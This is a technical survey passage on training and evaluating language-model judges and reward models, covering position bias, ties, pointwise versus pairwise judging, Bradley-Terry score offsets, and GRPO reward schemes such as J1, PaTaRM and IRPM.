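Judges can become more consistent without special treatment of answer order. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained two judges, FARE-8B and FARE-20B, on up to 2.5 million examples. About a third were pairwise comparisons, and the rest covered tasks such as rating single answers and finding errors in individual steps. For each example, the model produced four judgements, and the researchers fine-tuned it to imitate a correct one if there was one.

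Across five pairwise benchmarks, the average flip rate fell from 27.5% to 17.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 22.2% to 17.1% for the 20-billion-parameter one. Consistency rose steadily during FARE-8B's training and during an earlier run from a different starting model. The researchers conclude that scaling up the data can reduce position bias. But as the judges saw more data, they also received more updates and became more accurate, and either change could have made them more consistent. A better test would train for just as long on a smaller dataset.

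General-purpose models did about as well without any of this training. On the same five benchmarks, gpt-oss-120B flipped on 15.9% of pairs and GPT-4.1 on 14.5%. In the J4R tests on ReasoningJudgeBench, OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate and most consistent judge, but it still flipped on 12.5%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may well flip less. So far, training has reduced flips but not eliminated them.

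### Averaging the two orders

A developer can also remove the effect of order after training, by running the judge both ways and averaging:

$$q(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(a,b) + 1 - p(b,a)\big].$$

Since $q(a,b) + q(b,a) = 1$, the result no longer depends on which answer comes first. The price is two runs per comparison.

In the toy model with a fixed bonus for the first answer, averaging over both orders always favours the better answer. The average is $\tfrac{1}{2}[\sigma(d+\beta)+\sigma(d-\beta)]$, which equals one half when $d=0$ and rises with $d$, so the averaged verdicts agree with the hidden scores. For the close pair with $d=0.3$, the average is about 0.57 in favour of $a$.

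Real judges need not have any such hidden scores. They may care most about accuracy when comparing A with B, about clarity when comparing B with C, and about length when comparing C with A. Averaging then leaves a cycle in place, as in this invented example:

| Pair | Chance that the first-named answer wins when shown first | Chance that the other answer wins when shown first | Average for the first-named answer |
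|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| C and A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

After averaging over both presentation orders, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. None of these verdicts depends on order, but no ranking fits all three.

This happens in practice too. Wang, Zhang and Choi found cycles in Llama-3.1-8B's pairwise verdicts, and the cycles remained after they combined the two orders. J1's joint reward and J4R's grouping don't target cycles either, because they link only the two orders of a single pair, not the verdict on A and B with the verdicts on C.

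### Forced choices between near-equal answers

Pairwise judges rarely declare a tie, even when two answers are equally good. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with prompts that asked for specific formatting, such as three paragraphs and certain keywords. They took answers that followed every instruction and made copies that followed them equally well but were more assertive, wordier or more flattering. They told four open-weight judges to consider only the formatting and allowed ties, but the judges declared a tie on only 2% to 7% of pairs. When the same models scored the answers separately from 1 to 7, the scores were equal for 85% to 93% of pairs.

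Those ties were correct, although a judge that gives every answer the same score would have done even better on this test.

Audio judges behave similarly. In the tests by Jeon and colleagues, when one recording had the better speaking style, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it 79% of the time, but it recognised only 18% of ties. GPT-4o Audio scored 69% and 4%. People scored about 86% and 85%, so the ties were not too subtle to hear.

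In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested how consistently a judge repeats such a choice. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two strong answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question, and also scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. On average, 13.6% of pairwise verdicts disagreed with the judge's own majority verdict for that question. Yagubyan calls this a flip rate, but it measures disagreement across repeated trials, not the effect of swapping the answers. The disagreement was concentrated in a minority of questions, and the median was only 4% to 6%.

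Yagubyan concludes that forced choices create winners where no real difference in quality exists, but the pairwise judges may have detected small, real differences. Single scores varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 on one question would be hard to dismiss as noise. Yagubyan tested whether one set of answers scored significantly higher across all 29 questions, and real differences on individual questions could cancel out in that test. The experiment can't show which explanation is right because the pairs have no correct labels.

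One verdict is weak evidence when the answers are close. On average, a majority vote had to include 11 trials to match the verdict of all 50 with 95% probability. Turning off random sampling reduced the disagreement to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

### The dispute over superficial preferences

Some researchers argue that putting two answers side by side draws the judge's attention to superficial differences, which they consider a worse problem than unstable verdicts. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two datasets. LLMBar-Adversarial has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. MT-Bench supplied 1,131 human judgements of ordinary chat answers. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label, in percent.

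| Judge | LLMBar-Adversarial: pointwise | LLMBar-Adversarial: pairwise | MT-Bench: pointwise | MT-Bench: pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Pointwise judging was more accurate than pairwise judging for every model on the deceptive pairs in LLMBar-Adversarial, but less accurate for every model on the ordinary pairs in MT-Bench. The MT-Bench result is an important qualification, though part of it may come from how the researchers collected scores. On LLMBar-Adversarial, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, which makes ties unlikely. On MT-Bench, they used the single score the judge wrote, so the pointwise judges probably tied on many pairs where people had a preference.

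The researchers also asked a pairwise judge to explain its verdicts, and read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the weaknesses of the worse answer but still chose that answer.

That suggested a remedy, PREPAIR, in which the judge analyses each answer without seeing the other, then reads both analyses before choosing. On LLMBar-Adversarial, it raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. When the judge wrote two analyses in the same format but with both answers in view, accuracy was only 37.6% and 68.7%. This is the best evidence that the other answer distorts the analysis, because only what the judge could see changed. On MT-Bench, PREPAIR kept most of the advantage of pairwise judging.

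Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer in an assertive, wordy or flattering style, and asked the judge again. Pairwise judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases, compared with about 9% for pointwise judges. The pairwise figures combine both orders of the answers, so position bias alone doesn't explain the gap.

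Superficial style may not explain the whole effect. The pairwise switch rates for assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites were 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%. Such different changes are unlikely to have nearly identical effects by chance, so rewriting itself may account for part of the result, perhaps because the new version was also a better answer. A neutral paraphrase would test this. Switch rates also measure changes of preference, not mistakes, and a judge with coarse scores will change its preference less often whatever the reason for the rewrite.

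J4R takes nearly the opposite view of comparison, arguing that a second answer gives the judge a reference point for its assessment. It cites evidence that people also find relative judgements easier than absolute ones.

Both sides could be right if comparison makes a judge more sensitive to every difference between two answers, relevant or not. That would explain why pairwise judges avoid ties, agree more with people on ordinary chat and are misled by answers designed to look good. A developer would then want to know whether relevant or irrelevant differences are more common in the answers being judged. The effect may also depend on the judge. On LLMBar-Adversarial, pairwise judging scored 16 points lower than pointwise judging with GPT-3.5-turbo but only 2 points lower with GPT-4o, and the gap could be smaller still for today's models.

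## What preference pairs can and cannot tell a scorer

Human annotators, like judge models, can score each answer alone or compare two. A developer who wants to train a pointwise judge often has only the annotators' comparisons to train it on.

To rate answers, an annotator has to turn impressions of quality into numbers and use the scale the same way for every prompt. One annotator may give 4 out of 5 to any competent answer while another reserves 4 for excellent ones, and either may become stricter during the day. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, count such inflated, conservative and drifting ratings among the reasons to ask for comparisons. If a strict annotator takes a point off everything, answers that deserve 4 and 3 get 3 and 2, but the annotator still prefers the first answer.

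*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that each answer has a fixed quality, that each annotator perceives it with some personal error, and that the annotator picks whichever answer seems better. An error that affects both answers equally cancels. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the exact share who prefer the first answer.

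### Cost, noise and agreement

A rating looks more informative than a comparison, because anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison but not the reverse. If people made the same errors either way, comparisons could never be the better label. Shah and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each of seven experiments, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to rate items or to compare them in pairs, then converted the ratings into comparisons. The successor paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), gives revised figures:

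| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when rating | Median time comparing | Median time rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
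| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks and took less time in all of them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because five of the seven gaps in error are four points or less, and the two tasks most like judging a chatbot's answers (judging taglines and search results) have no right answers, so "error" there means disagreement between workers. The comparison version showed the items in pairs, so workers presumably gave about half as many answers. Time fell by less than half in five tasks, so a single comparison may have taken longer than a single rating.

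For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values from the answers of five workers at a time. Comparisons gave a better ranking than ratings on all three. For distances between cities, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.55 from comparisons and 0.09 from ratings. Comparisons also gave smaller numerical errors on two of the three tasks, but only after the researchers had supplied the scale themselves. Judgments about which distance is longer cannot determine either distance in miles, however many are collected.

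Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and preferences for pairs of answers from language models. Usually three to five annotators rated both answers in a pair on five-point scales, then stated which was better and by how much, with no option to declare a tie. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. But when the two ratings were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases, so the five-point scale failed to record many differences that people could see.

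The comparisons were noisy too. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.49 at first. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers dropped outlying annotations, disputed pairs and pairs with no clear overall preference. Agreement on helpfulness ratings was lower, at 0.79, but some of that difference must come from which pairs the researchers kept. The annotators also saw both answers while rating, which probably made their ratings more consistent than ratings of isolated answers would be.

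The two kinds of label produced about equally accurate reward models. Starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model trained to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench. A plain Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5%, and one that weighted each pair's loss by the strength of the preference scored 92.7%. Training on ratings first and then on weighted pairs gave 93.7%, which suggests that the two kinds of label carry different information. The researchers chose among saved versions of each model by RewardBench score, so differences of a few tenths mean little. *Poolwise* (2026) compared the Bradley–Terry loss with regression on much smaller models, using the same training settings for both. Bradley–Terry was modestly more accurate on held-out pairs, with 73% against 69% at 0.6 billion parameters and 75% against 72% at 1.7 billion.

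### A judge trained on expert ratings

The higher cost of ratings matters less if a few hundred are enough. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes such a case, in which experts rated critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B to output a single digit from 0 to 9 without writing any reasoning. The score was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the model's probabilities, which removes sampling noise. The training target was a bell curve around the expert's rating, so training penalized small errors less than large ones.

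In the main experiments, three passes through the training data closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger judge. On one split of the data, twelve passes over only 262 rated critiques reduced ranking error on unseen critiques from 0.111 to 0.053.

Training on ratings also corrected overly high scores, which comparisons can miss. On one test split, experts rated some model-written critiques 0.1 or lower out of 1. The untrained model gave 29% of these critiques at least 0.9, while the trained model gave none of them such a score. A preference pair would reveal this mistake only if it matched the bad critique with a better one and the model ranked them wrongly.

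Most of the improvement came from recognising weak critiques, and the domain is narrow. The researchers haven't yet used the judge to train another model, and they expect reward hacking to be a major problem when they do.

### What the labels leave undetermined

Since Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on score differences, adding any amount $b(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the answer changes nothing:

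$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_c)+b(x)]-[r(x,y_r)+b(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is also the same, so the labels do not determine $b(x)$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model's raw score is not an absolute measure of utility.

To count the missing information, one can draw each answer as a point and a line between any two answers an annotator has compared. Shah and colleagues note that comparisons can't determine the scores unless the lines connect all the points, and even then the same offset can be added to every score without changing any comparison. Ordinary preference data only compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has at least one separate group of connected points, and a dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves at least 10,000 offsets undetermined. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can't set each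 offset independently. The offsets will follow some pattern set by the network and its earlier training rather than by the labels.

The Bradley–Terry model converts the score gap between two responses to the same prompt into a preference probability. A gap of 1 predicts that the higher-scoring response is preferred 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. But many datasets have only one verdict per pair, and once the scorer ranks a pair correctly, widening the gap always lowers the loss on that pair. Widening it from 2 to 4 reduces the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. How far the scores spread out therefore depends partly on how long training lasts.

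A reward that checks only which score is higher, like J1's, constrains the scores even less. If the right order is A, B, C, then scores of 9, 8 and 4 earn the same reward as scores of 9, 1 and 0.9. Any rescaling that preserves the order within a prompt earns the same reward, and the rescaling can differ from prompt to prompt.

Sun and colleagues consider this freedom harmless for selecting answers, since any order-preserving rescaling keeps the best answer ranked first. They propose replacing the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier that predicts from one answer whether it won its comparison, and using that prediction as the score. However, their definition of a correct order also covers answers to different prompts, and pairs from the same prompt contain no information about how those answers compare.

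### Two prompts and one pass mark

Suppose answers with a true quality of 7 or more are good enough to use. A judge scores three answers to each of two prompts, but its scores are 2.5 points too low on the first prompt and 2.5 points too high on the second.

| Answer | True quality | Judge's score | Good enough? | Passes at 7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, answer A | 9 | 6.5 | yes | no |
| Prompt 1, answer B | 8 | 5.5 | yes | no |
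| Prompt 1, answer C | 4 | 1.5 | no | no |
| Prompt 2, answer D | 7 | 9.5 | yes | yes |
| Prompt 2, answer E | 5 | 7.5 | no | yes |
| Prompt 2, answer F | 2 | 4.5 | no | no |

The judge ranks both sets of answers correctly, and its scores give the same Bradley–Terry predictions as the true qualities. Yet a pass mark of 7 rejects two good answers and accepts a bad one. No other pass mark would fix this, because accepting B requires a mark of 5.5 or lower, while rejecting E requires one above 7.5.

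Best-of-n selection still works, since it picks A for the first prompt and D for the second. GRPO also works, because subtracting the group's average removes the offset. The advantages for A, B and C are +0.93, +0.46 and −1.39 with either the judge's scores or the true qualities.

Rescaling scores without changing their order can do more harm in GRPO than in best-of-n. If the judge gave A, B and C scores of 9, 1 and 0.9, the advantages would be +1.41, −0.69 and −0.72. Training would then discourage B, a good answer that it would otherwise reinforce, while best-of-n would still pick A.

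Any use that compares scores from different prompts can go wrong, such as keeping the top tenth of a whole dataset, sending a question to a stronger model when the score is low, or blocking answers below a safety threshold. For routing and safety decisions, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer that converts scores into probabilities. In the example above, that layer would need to take the prompt into account, because any increasing function of the score alone would still put E above B. Song and colleagues describe pointwise scores as comparable across candidate sets, which is true for different sets of answers to one prompt but doesn't extend to different prompts.

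The best reward model in HelpSteer2-Preference started from a model that predicted ratings between 0 and 4, but training on pairs and then extrapolating the weights did not preserve that scale. Its scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and an answer with a score of −15 was as likely to be the better one of its pair as the worse one. HelpSteer2-Preference recommends using the rating-trained model to filter by a fixed threshold, and using Bradley–Terry scores only to compare answers to the same prompt.

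A developer can look for prompt effects by comparing average scores on different groups of prompts. *Poolwise* compares the longer and shorter halves of a set of prompts for seventeen released reward models. Answers to long prompts may really be worse, so a gap between the averages doesn't prove that there is an arbitrary offset.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun and colleagues suggest asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts. If comparisons already link all the answers within each prompt, directly or indirectly, 9,999 well-placed, noise-free comparisons would connect 10,000 prompts. The scores would then be determined except for a single constant that could be added to all of them.

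They argue that comparing answers to different prompts would make the labels more accurate. They assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when two answers differ more in quality, and prove that, under certain conditions, answers to different prompts differ more on average than answers to the same prompt. In one of their calculations, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and doubling the spread in answer quality raises this to 77.8%.

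The proof assumes that an annotator's accuracy depends only on the difference in quality between two answers, whether or not they respond to the same prompt. That seems doubtful, because deciding whether a decent poem is better than a slightly flawed mathematical proof requires a common standard for both, which is also what makes ratings difficult.

### Regression on ratings and on their differences

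Even a developer who has ratings may choose to train on differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, studied when this helps. Their data contain a numerical rating $r$ for each of several answers to each prompt, so the study compares two uses of ratings, not ratings with preference labels. Value regression fits a scorer $f$ to each rating separately. Value-difference regression fits the difference between two answers to the same prompt. For one pair of answers $a$ and $a'$, the losses are

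$$\text{value: } (f(x,a)-r)^2+(f(x,a')-r')^2, \qquad \text{difference: } \big([f(x,a)-f(x,a')]-[r-r']\big)^2.$$

The analysis assumes that the true reward is $f^*(x,a)+b^*(x)$, where the scorer can learn $f^*$ but $b^*$ may be any function of the prompt. Subtracting the ratings of two answers to the same prompt cancels $b^*$. Value regression has to fit $b^*$ too, and if the scorer isn't flexible enough, the error can distort its ranking of the answers.

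A simplified version of one of their examples illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a scorer has one adjustable number $\theta$ and predicts $\theta$ for an ordinary answer and $2\theta$ for an excellent one. The true values are 3 and 6, and 1% of answers are excellent. Value regression can learn $\theta=3$ from ordinary answers alone. Two answers of the same kind differ only by noise, so difference regression learns only from the roughly 2% of pairs that contain one of each kind, and its estimate varies more from sample to sample. But if something about the prompt adds 1 to every rating, value regression gives $\theta\approx 3.98$ and overestimates the gap between ordinary and excellent answers by a third. Difference regression still estimates the gap correctly because the added 1 cancels when the ratings are subtracted (7 − 4 = 3).

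Lee and colleagues prove that neither value regression nor difference regression is always better for linear scorers, and their simulations show the same result. Without prompt disturbance, value regression made better choices in every simulated problem at every tested setting that produced informative pairs. When such pairs were rare, difference regression became the better method as the disturbance grew.

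They also trained linear scorers on a language model's internal representations of answers to 800 prompts, then used them to choose answers to 200 new prompts. With at least 64 rated answers per prompt, difference regression lost significantly less reward through poor choices, for each of the three reward models used to supply ratings. With 512, the loss was 10% to 24% smaller. With fewer than 64, the advantage was inconsistent. Human annotators rarely rate 64 answers to one prompt. The ratings also came from reward models, so the experiment doesn't measure prompt disturbance in human ratings.

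Difference regression also uses the size of each gap, which an ordinary preference label omits. Lee and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same trade-off holds for Bradley–Terry training. They note that a term that depends only on the prompt does not change the optimal policy in standard reinforcement learning from preferences, so it need not be a problem when the scores are used only as rewards.

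### Are judges better at comparing than at measuring?

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues that language models' scores are poor measurements but useful for comparisons. Sood reanalyzed 480 answers that GPT-4.1-nano had scored individually, using GPT-5's scores as the reference. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.390, and GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of the answers the same score, 0.85. Sood then formed all 111,400 pairs of answers whose reference scores differed. In the pairs where GPT-4.1-nano's scores also differed, they ranked the two answers in the same order as the reference 73.6% of the time.

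The correlation of 0.390 and the pairwise agreement of 73.6% differ less than they seem to, because the agreement figure leaves out ties, which made up about 40% of the pairs. If each tie counts as half right, agreement falls to 64.1%. Two sets of normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.39 would agree on about 63% of pairs, so the comparisons seem to add little to what the correlation already measured. The test used no pairwise judge, and the pairs came from the pooled answers instead of from answers to the same prompt, so prompt offsets could have affected them too.

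Only 49 pairs shared a prompt. GPT-4.1-nano tied on 46.9% of them and was right on 22 of the other 26, or 84.6%. However, 18 of those 26 pairs included an answer from a deliberately unhelpful model. GPT-4.1-nano got all 18 right, but only four of the remaining eight.

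## Training a scoring judge from preference pairs

A preference label shows which of two answers is better but not what score either deserves, so Whitehouse and colleagues trained their pointwise judge with distant supervision.

The term "distant supervision" comes from relation extraction, the task of finding facts such as "X was born in Y" in text. Mintz and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, had no sentences labeled with the facts they express. They used Freebase, a large database of known facts, and assumed that a sentence naming two related things probably expresses the relation between them. If the database records that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, then "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" is correctly labeled as stating her birthplace, but "Marie Curie gave a lecture in Warsaw" wrongly gets the same label. Mintz and colleagues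 combined the evidence from all sentences that mention the same two names, so that one misleading sentence counted for less.

Training a judge from preference pairs has a similar weakness. Each label applies only to the pair, so training can reward a wrong score even when the label is correct. Most methods since J1 use a similar remedy, sampling several scores for each answer and comparing each score with all those sampled for the other answer.

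### The J1 recipe

Whitehouse and colleagues built 22,000 preference pairs without human labelling. About 17,000 of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 5,000 from MATH, a set of competition problems. For a MATH problem, the rejected answer is a model's solution that doesn't reach the known result. Chat prompts have no known result, so a model first writes a slightly different instruction and then a good response to it, which becomes the rejected answer to the original prompt.

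For example, one prompt asks whether a table can be to the right of a bag and to the left of a box while the bag is to the right of the box. This arrangement is impossible. The altered prompt describes a possible arrangement, so a good answer to it concludes "possible", which is wrong for the original prompt.

Pairs in which one answer responds to a different question probably suit a pointwise judge, because such an answer often looks wrong on its own. They offer less practice with pairs in which both answers address the prompt and one is only slightly better.

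J1 splits each pair into two prompts, each containing the question and one of the answers. The judge starts as an ordinary Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters. It writes its reasoning and a score from 0 to 10, and it does this five times for each prompt. If $s^c$ is a score for the chosen answer and $s^r$ a score for the rejected one, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s^c > s^r,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

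and GRPO then reinforces the reasoning and the scores that earned it. (A tie presumably earns nothing, since every pair has a winner.) Only the prompt and the model's earlier training set the scale of the scores.

During training, the pointwise judge's outputs settled at 300 to 400 tokens, compared with about 500 for most pairwise versions. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute the shorter outputs to the lack of comparisons in the pointwise judge's reasoning.

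### Good scores with bad partners

Suppose a judge scores each answer four times. It gives the chosen answer 8, 7, 6 and 9, and the rejected answer 5, 8, 7 and 6. The averages are 7.5 and 6.5, so the judge ranks the pair correctly on average.

Whitehouse and colleagues do not specify how J1 matches the samples for the two answers. The simplest way is to pair them in order. The chosen answer's scores of 8, 7, 6 and 9 are then compared with the rejected answer's 5, 8, 7 and 6, which gives the chosen answer rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1.

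The 7 is a sensible score for the better answer, but it was paired with the highest score that the rejected answer received. Training therefore discourages the reasoning behind the 7 as strongly as the reasoning behind the 6. If the 7 had been paired with the 5 or the 6, training would have reinforced the reasoning behind it.

With random matching, the 7 would win half the time, so its reward would be right on average but noisy. Comparing each score with all of the other answer's scores removes the noise from matching, but it doesn't help when those scores are all wrong in the same direction. If the judge gives the rejected answer an 8 every time, a 7 for the chosen answer loses under every method below. If the judge also gives the chosen answer a 7 every time, all rewards within each group are equal, so the pair provides no training signal for GRPO even though the judge consistently gets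 it wrong.

### Comparing each score with a group

Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, reward a score when it falls on the correct side of the other answer's average. Write $s_i^c$ for the $i$-th score of the chosen answer, $s_j^r$ for the $j$-th score of the rejected answer, and $\bar{s}^c$ and $\bar{s}^r$ for the two averages. The rewards are

$$R(s_i^c) = \mathbb{1}[s_i^c > \bar{s}^r]\, f(s_i^c - \bar{s}^r), \qquad R(s_j^r) = \mathbb{1}[s_j^r < \bar{s}^c]\, f(\bar{s}^c - s_j^r),$$

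where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The function $f$ sets the size of the reward. In the graded version it is 1.2 for a gap of up to two points and 1.4 for a larger gap.

Song and colleagues use almost the same test in their main method, IRPM-Mean. A score for the chosen answer gets +1 if $s_i^c > \bar{s}^r + \delta$ and −1 otherwise, and a score for the rejected answer gets +1 if $s_j^r < \bar{s}^c - \delta$ and −1 otherwise, where the margin $\delta$ is at least zero. They also tried replacing the average with the median (IRPM-Median) and with the stricter end of a 95% confidence interval around the average (IRPM-Interval).

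IRPM-AUC uses win rates instead. With $G$ samples per answer,

$$R(s_i^c) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\mathbb{1}[s_i^c > s_j^r], \qquad R(s_j^r) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\mathbb{1}[s_i^c > s_j^r].$$

The name refers to the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how often a positive example outranks a negative one. *CE-RM* (Hu, He et al., 2026) uses the same win rate for scores, but compares only scores that the judge produced under the same written criteria.

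The table shows each method applied to the eight scores above, with $\delta = 0$ and assuming every output has the right format. IRPM-Preference, in the last row, rewards the size of the gap.

| Method | Chosen: 8 | 7 | 6 | 9 | Rejected: 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PaTaRM, graded | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
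| IRPM-Mean | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| IRPM-Median | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| IRPM-Interval | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| IRPM-AUC, CE-RM | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| IRPM-Preference | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

PaTaRM and IRPM-Mean both reward the chosen answer's score of 7 because it is above the rejected average of 6.5. IRPM-AUC gives it 0.5, the average reward it would get under random one-to-one matching. But GRPO compares that 0.5 with the group's average reward of 0.625, so the 7 still gets a negative advantage, −0.45. IRPM-Mean gives it an advantage of +0.58, the same as for the 8 and the 9. IRPM-AUC's win rates remove the noise from one-to-one matching but still favor the highest scores in the chosen group, while IRPM-Mean treats all scores above the rejected average alike.

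With an even number of samples, IRPM-Median uses the lower of the two middle scores, which makes the test easier for the chosen answer and harder for the rejected one. The rejected answer's 7 therefore fails under IRPM-Median but passes under IRPM-Mean. With so few samples, the confidence intervals in IRPM-Interval are wide, running from about 5.4 to 9.6 for the chosen answer and from 4.4 to 8.6 for the rejected one, so only the 9 and the 5 earn a positive reward. Song and colleagues found that IRPM-Interval gave the judge much sparser training signals.

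The margin $\delta$ in IRPM-Mean depends on how strongly annotators preferred the chosen answer. It is 0 for pairs marked "better" and 1 for pairs marked "much better". In the example, a margin of 1 would require the chosen answer's scores to exceed 7.5, so the 7 would fail again.

### Why rewarding the gap made training collapse

Song and colleagues derive their rewards from the Bradley–Terry model. A generative judge's score varies from sample to sample, so they define the chance that the chosen answer wins as the average of $\sigma(s^c - s^r)$ over independent samples of the two scores. They estimate it by averaging over all $G^2$ ways to pair a score for one answer with a score for the other:

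$$\hat{p} = \operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\; \sigma\big(s_i^c - s_j^r\big).$$

In the worked example, $\hat{p}$ is 0.66. Under IRPM-Preference, each score's reward is its own average in this sum, so the 9 receives a reward of 0.89 and the 6 receives 0.40. This version is the closest to Bradley–Terry, but it was the only one of the five whose training collapsed when the researchers tested them on Qwen3-32B. The derivation therefore does little to explain why IRPM-Mean works, since IRPM-Mean drops the logistic function.

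Because $\sigma$ keeps rising as the score gap grows, the judge can always increase its reward by pushing the scores further apart, even after it has ranked the pair correctly. The Bradley–Terry loss gives a scalar model the same incentive, but it nearly vanishes once the scores are well separated. GRPO keeps the incentive from shrinking by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the judge always gives the rejected answer a 2 and gives the chosen answer 9.0, 9.1, 9.2 and 9.3. The four rewards range only from 0.9991 to 0.9993, but after normalisation the advantages are −1.39, −0.40, +0.49 and +1.30. Training therefore reinforces the 9.3 about as strongly as the 9 in the earlier example (+1.23), although the judge already separates this pair by a wide margin. Under IRPM-Mean or IRPM-AUC, all four scores would earn the full reward, so every advantage would be zero and training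 would not favour any of them.

Song and colleagues also tracked score variance during training. It kept growing under IRPM-Preference until training became unstable. IRPM-AUC had the second-highest variance, which they attribute to its comparisons with individual samples. IRPM-Mean and IRPM-Median had the lowest.

Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, had the same problem with a judge that scores generated and edited images. They first trained it on about 48,000 examples with written criteria, assessments and scores, then used about 4,000 preference pairs to teach it to distinguish similar images more sharply. A Bradley–Terry reward pushed the preferred images' scores steadily up and the others' down, which distorted the fine-grained scale the judge had learned from the annotations. The team replaced it with a reward of 1 for any score that beats the other group's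 average by a fixed margin $m$, and 0 otherwise, so a wider gap does not increase the reward. This rule is nearly the same as IRPM-Mean.

Bai and colleagues compute advantages over both images' scores together, while Song and colleagues normalise the two groups separately. Suppose the chosen answer gets 8 four times, the rejected one gets 5, 5, 5 and 9, and no margin is required. Every score except the 9 earns the reward. With separate groups, the 8s have equal rewards, so they contribute nothing. With a joint group, each 8 gets an advantage of +0.38 and the 9 gets −2.65, so training also reinforces the correct scores for the chosen answer.

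#### A conflicting result from PaTaRM

Jian and colleagues found that a fixed reward could fail too. They compared the graded $f$ with a reward of 1.3 for any gap in the right direction. The 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training with the fixed reward but not with the graded one. They argue that because the judge received full reward for even a marginal lead, the gap between good and bad answers shrank until noise could reverse it.

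A fixed reward alone does not easily explain the collapse, however. Normalisation cancels the reward's size, so if GRPO treats each answer's scores as a separate group, rewards of 1.3 and 0 give the same advantages as IRPM's rewards of +1 and −1. Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge with the +1/−1 rule and no margin, and it improved without trouble. The two projects used different data, prompts and starting points, any of which could have caused the collapse.

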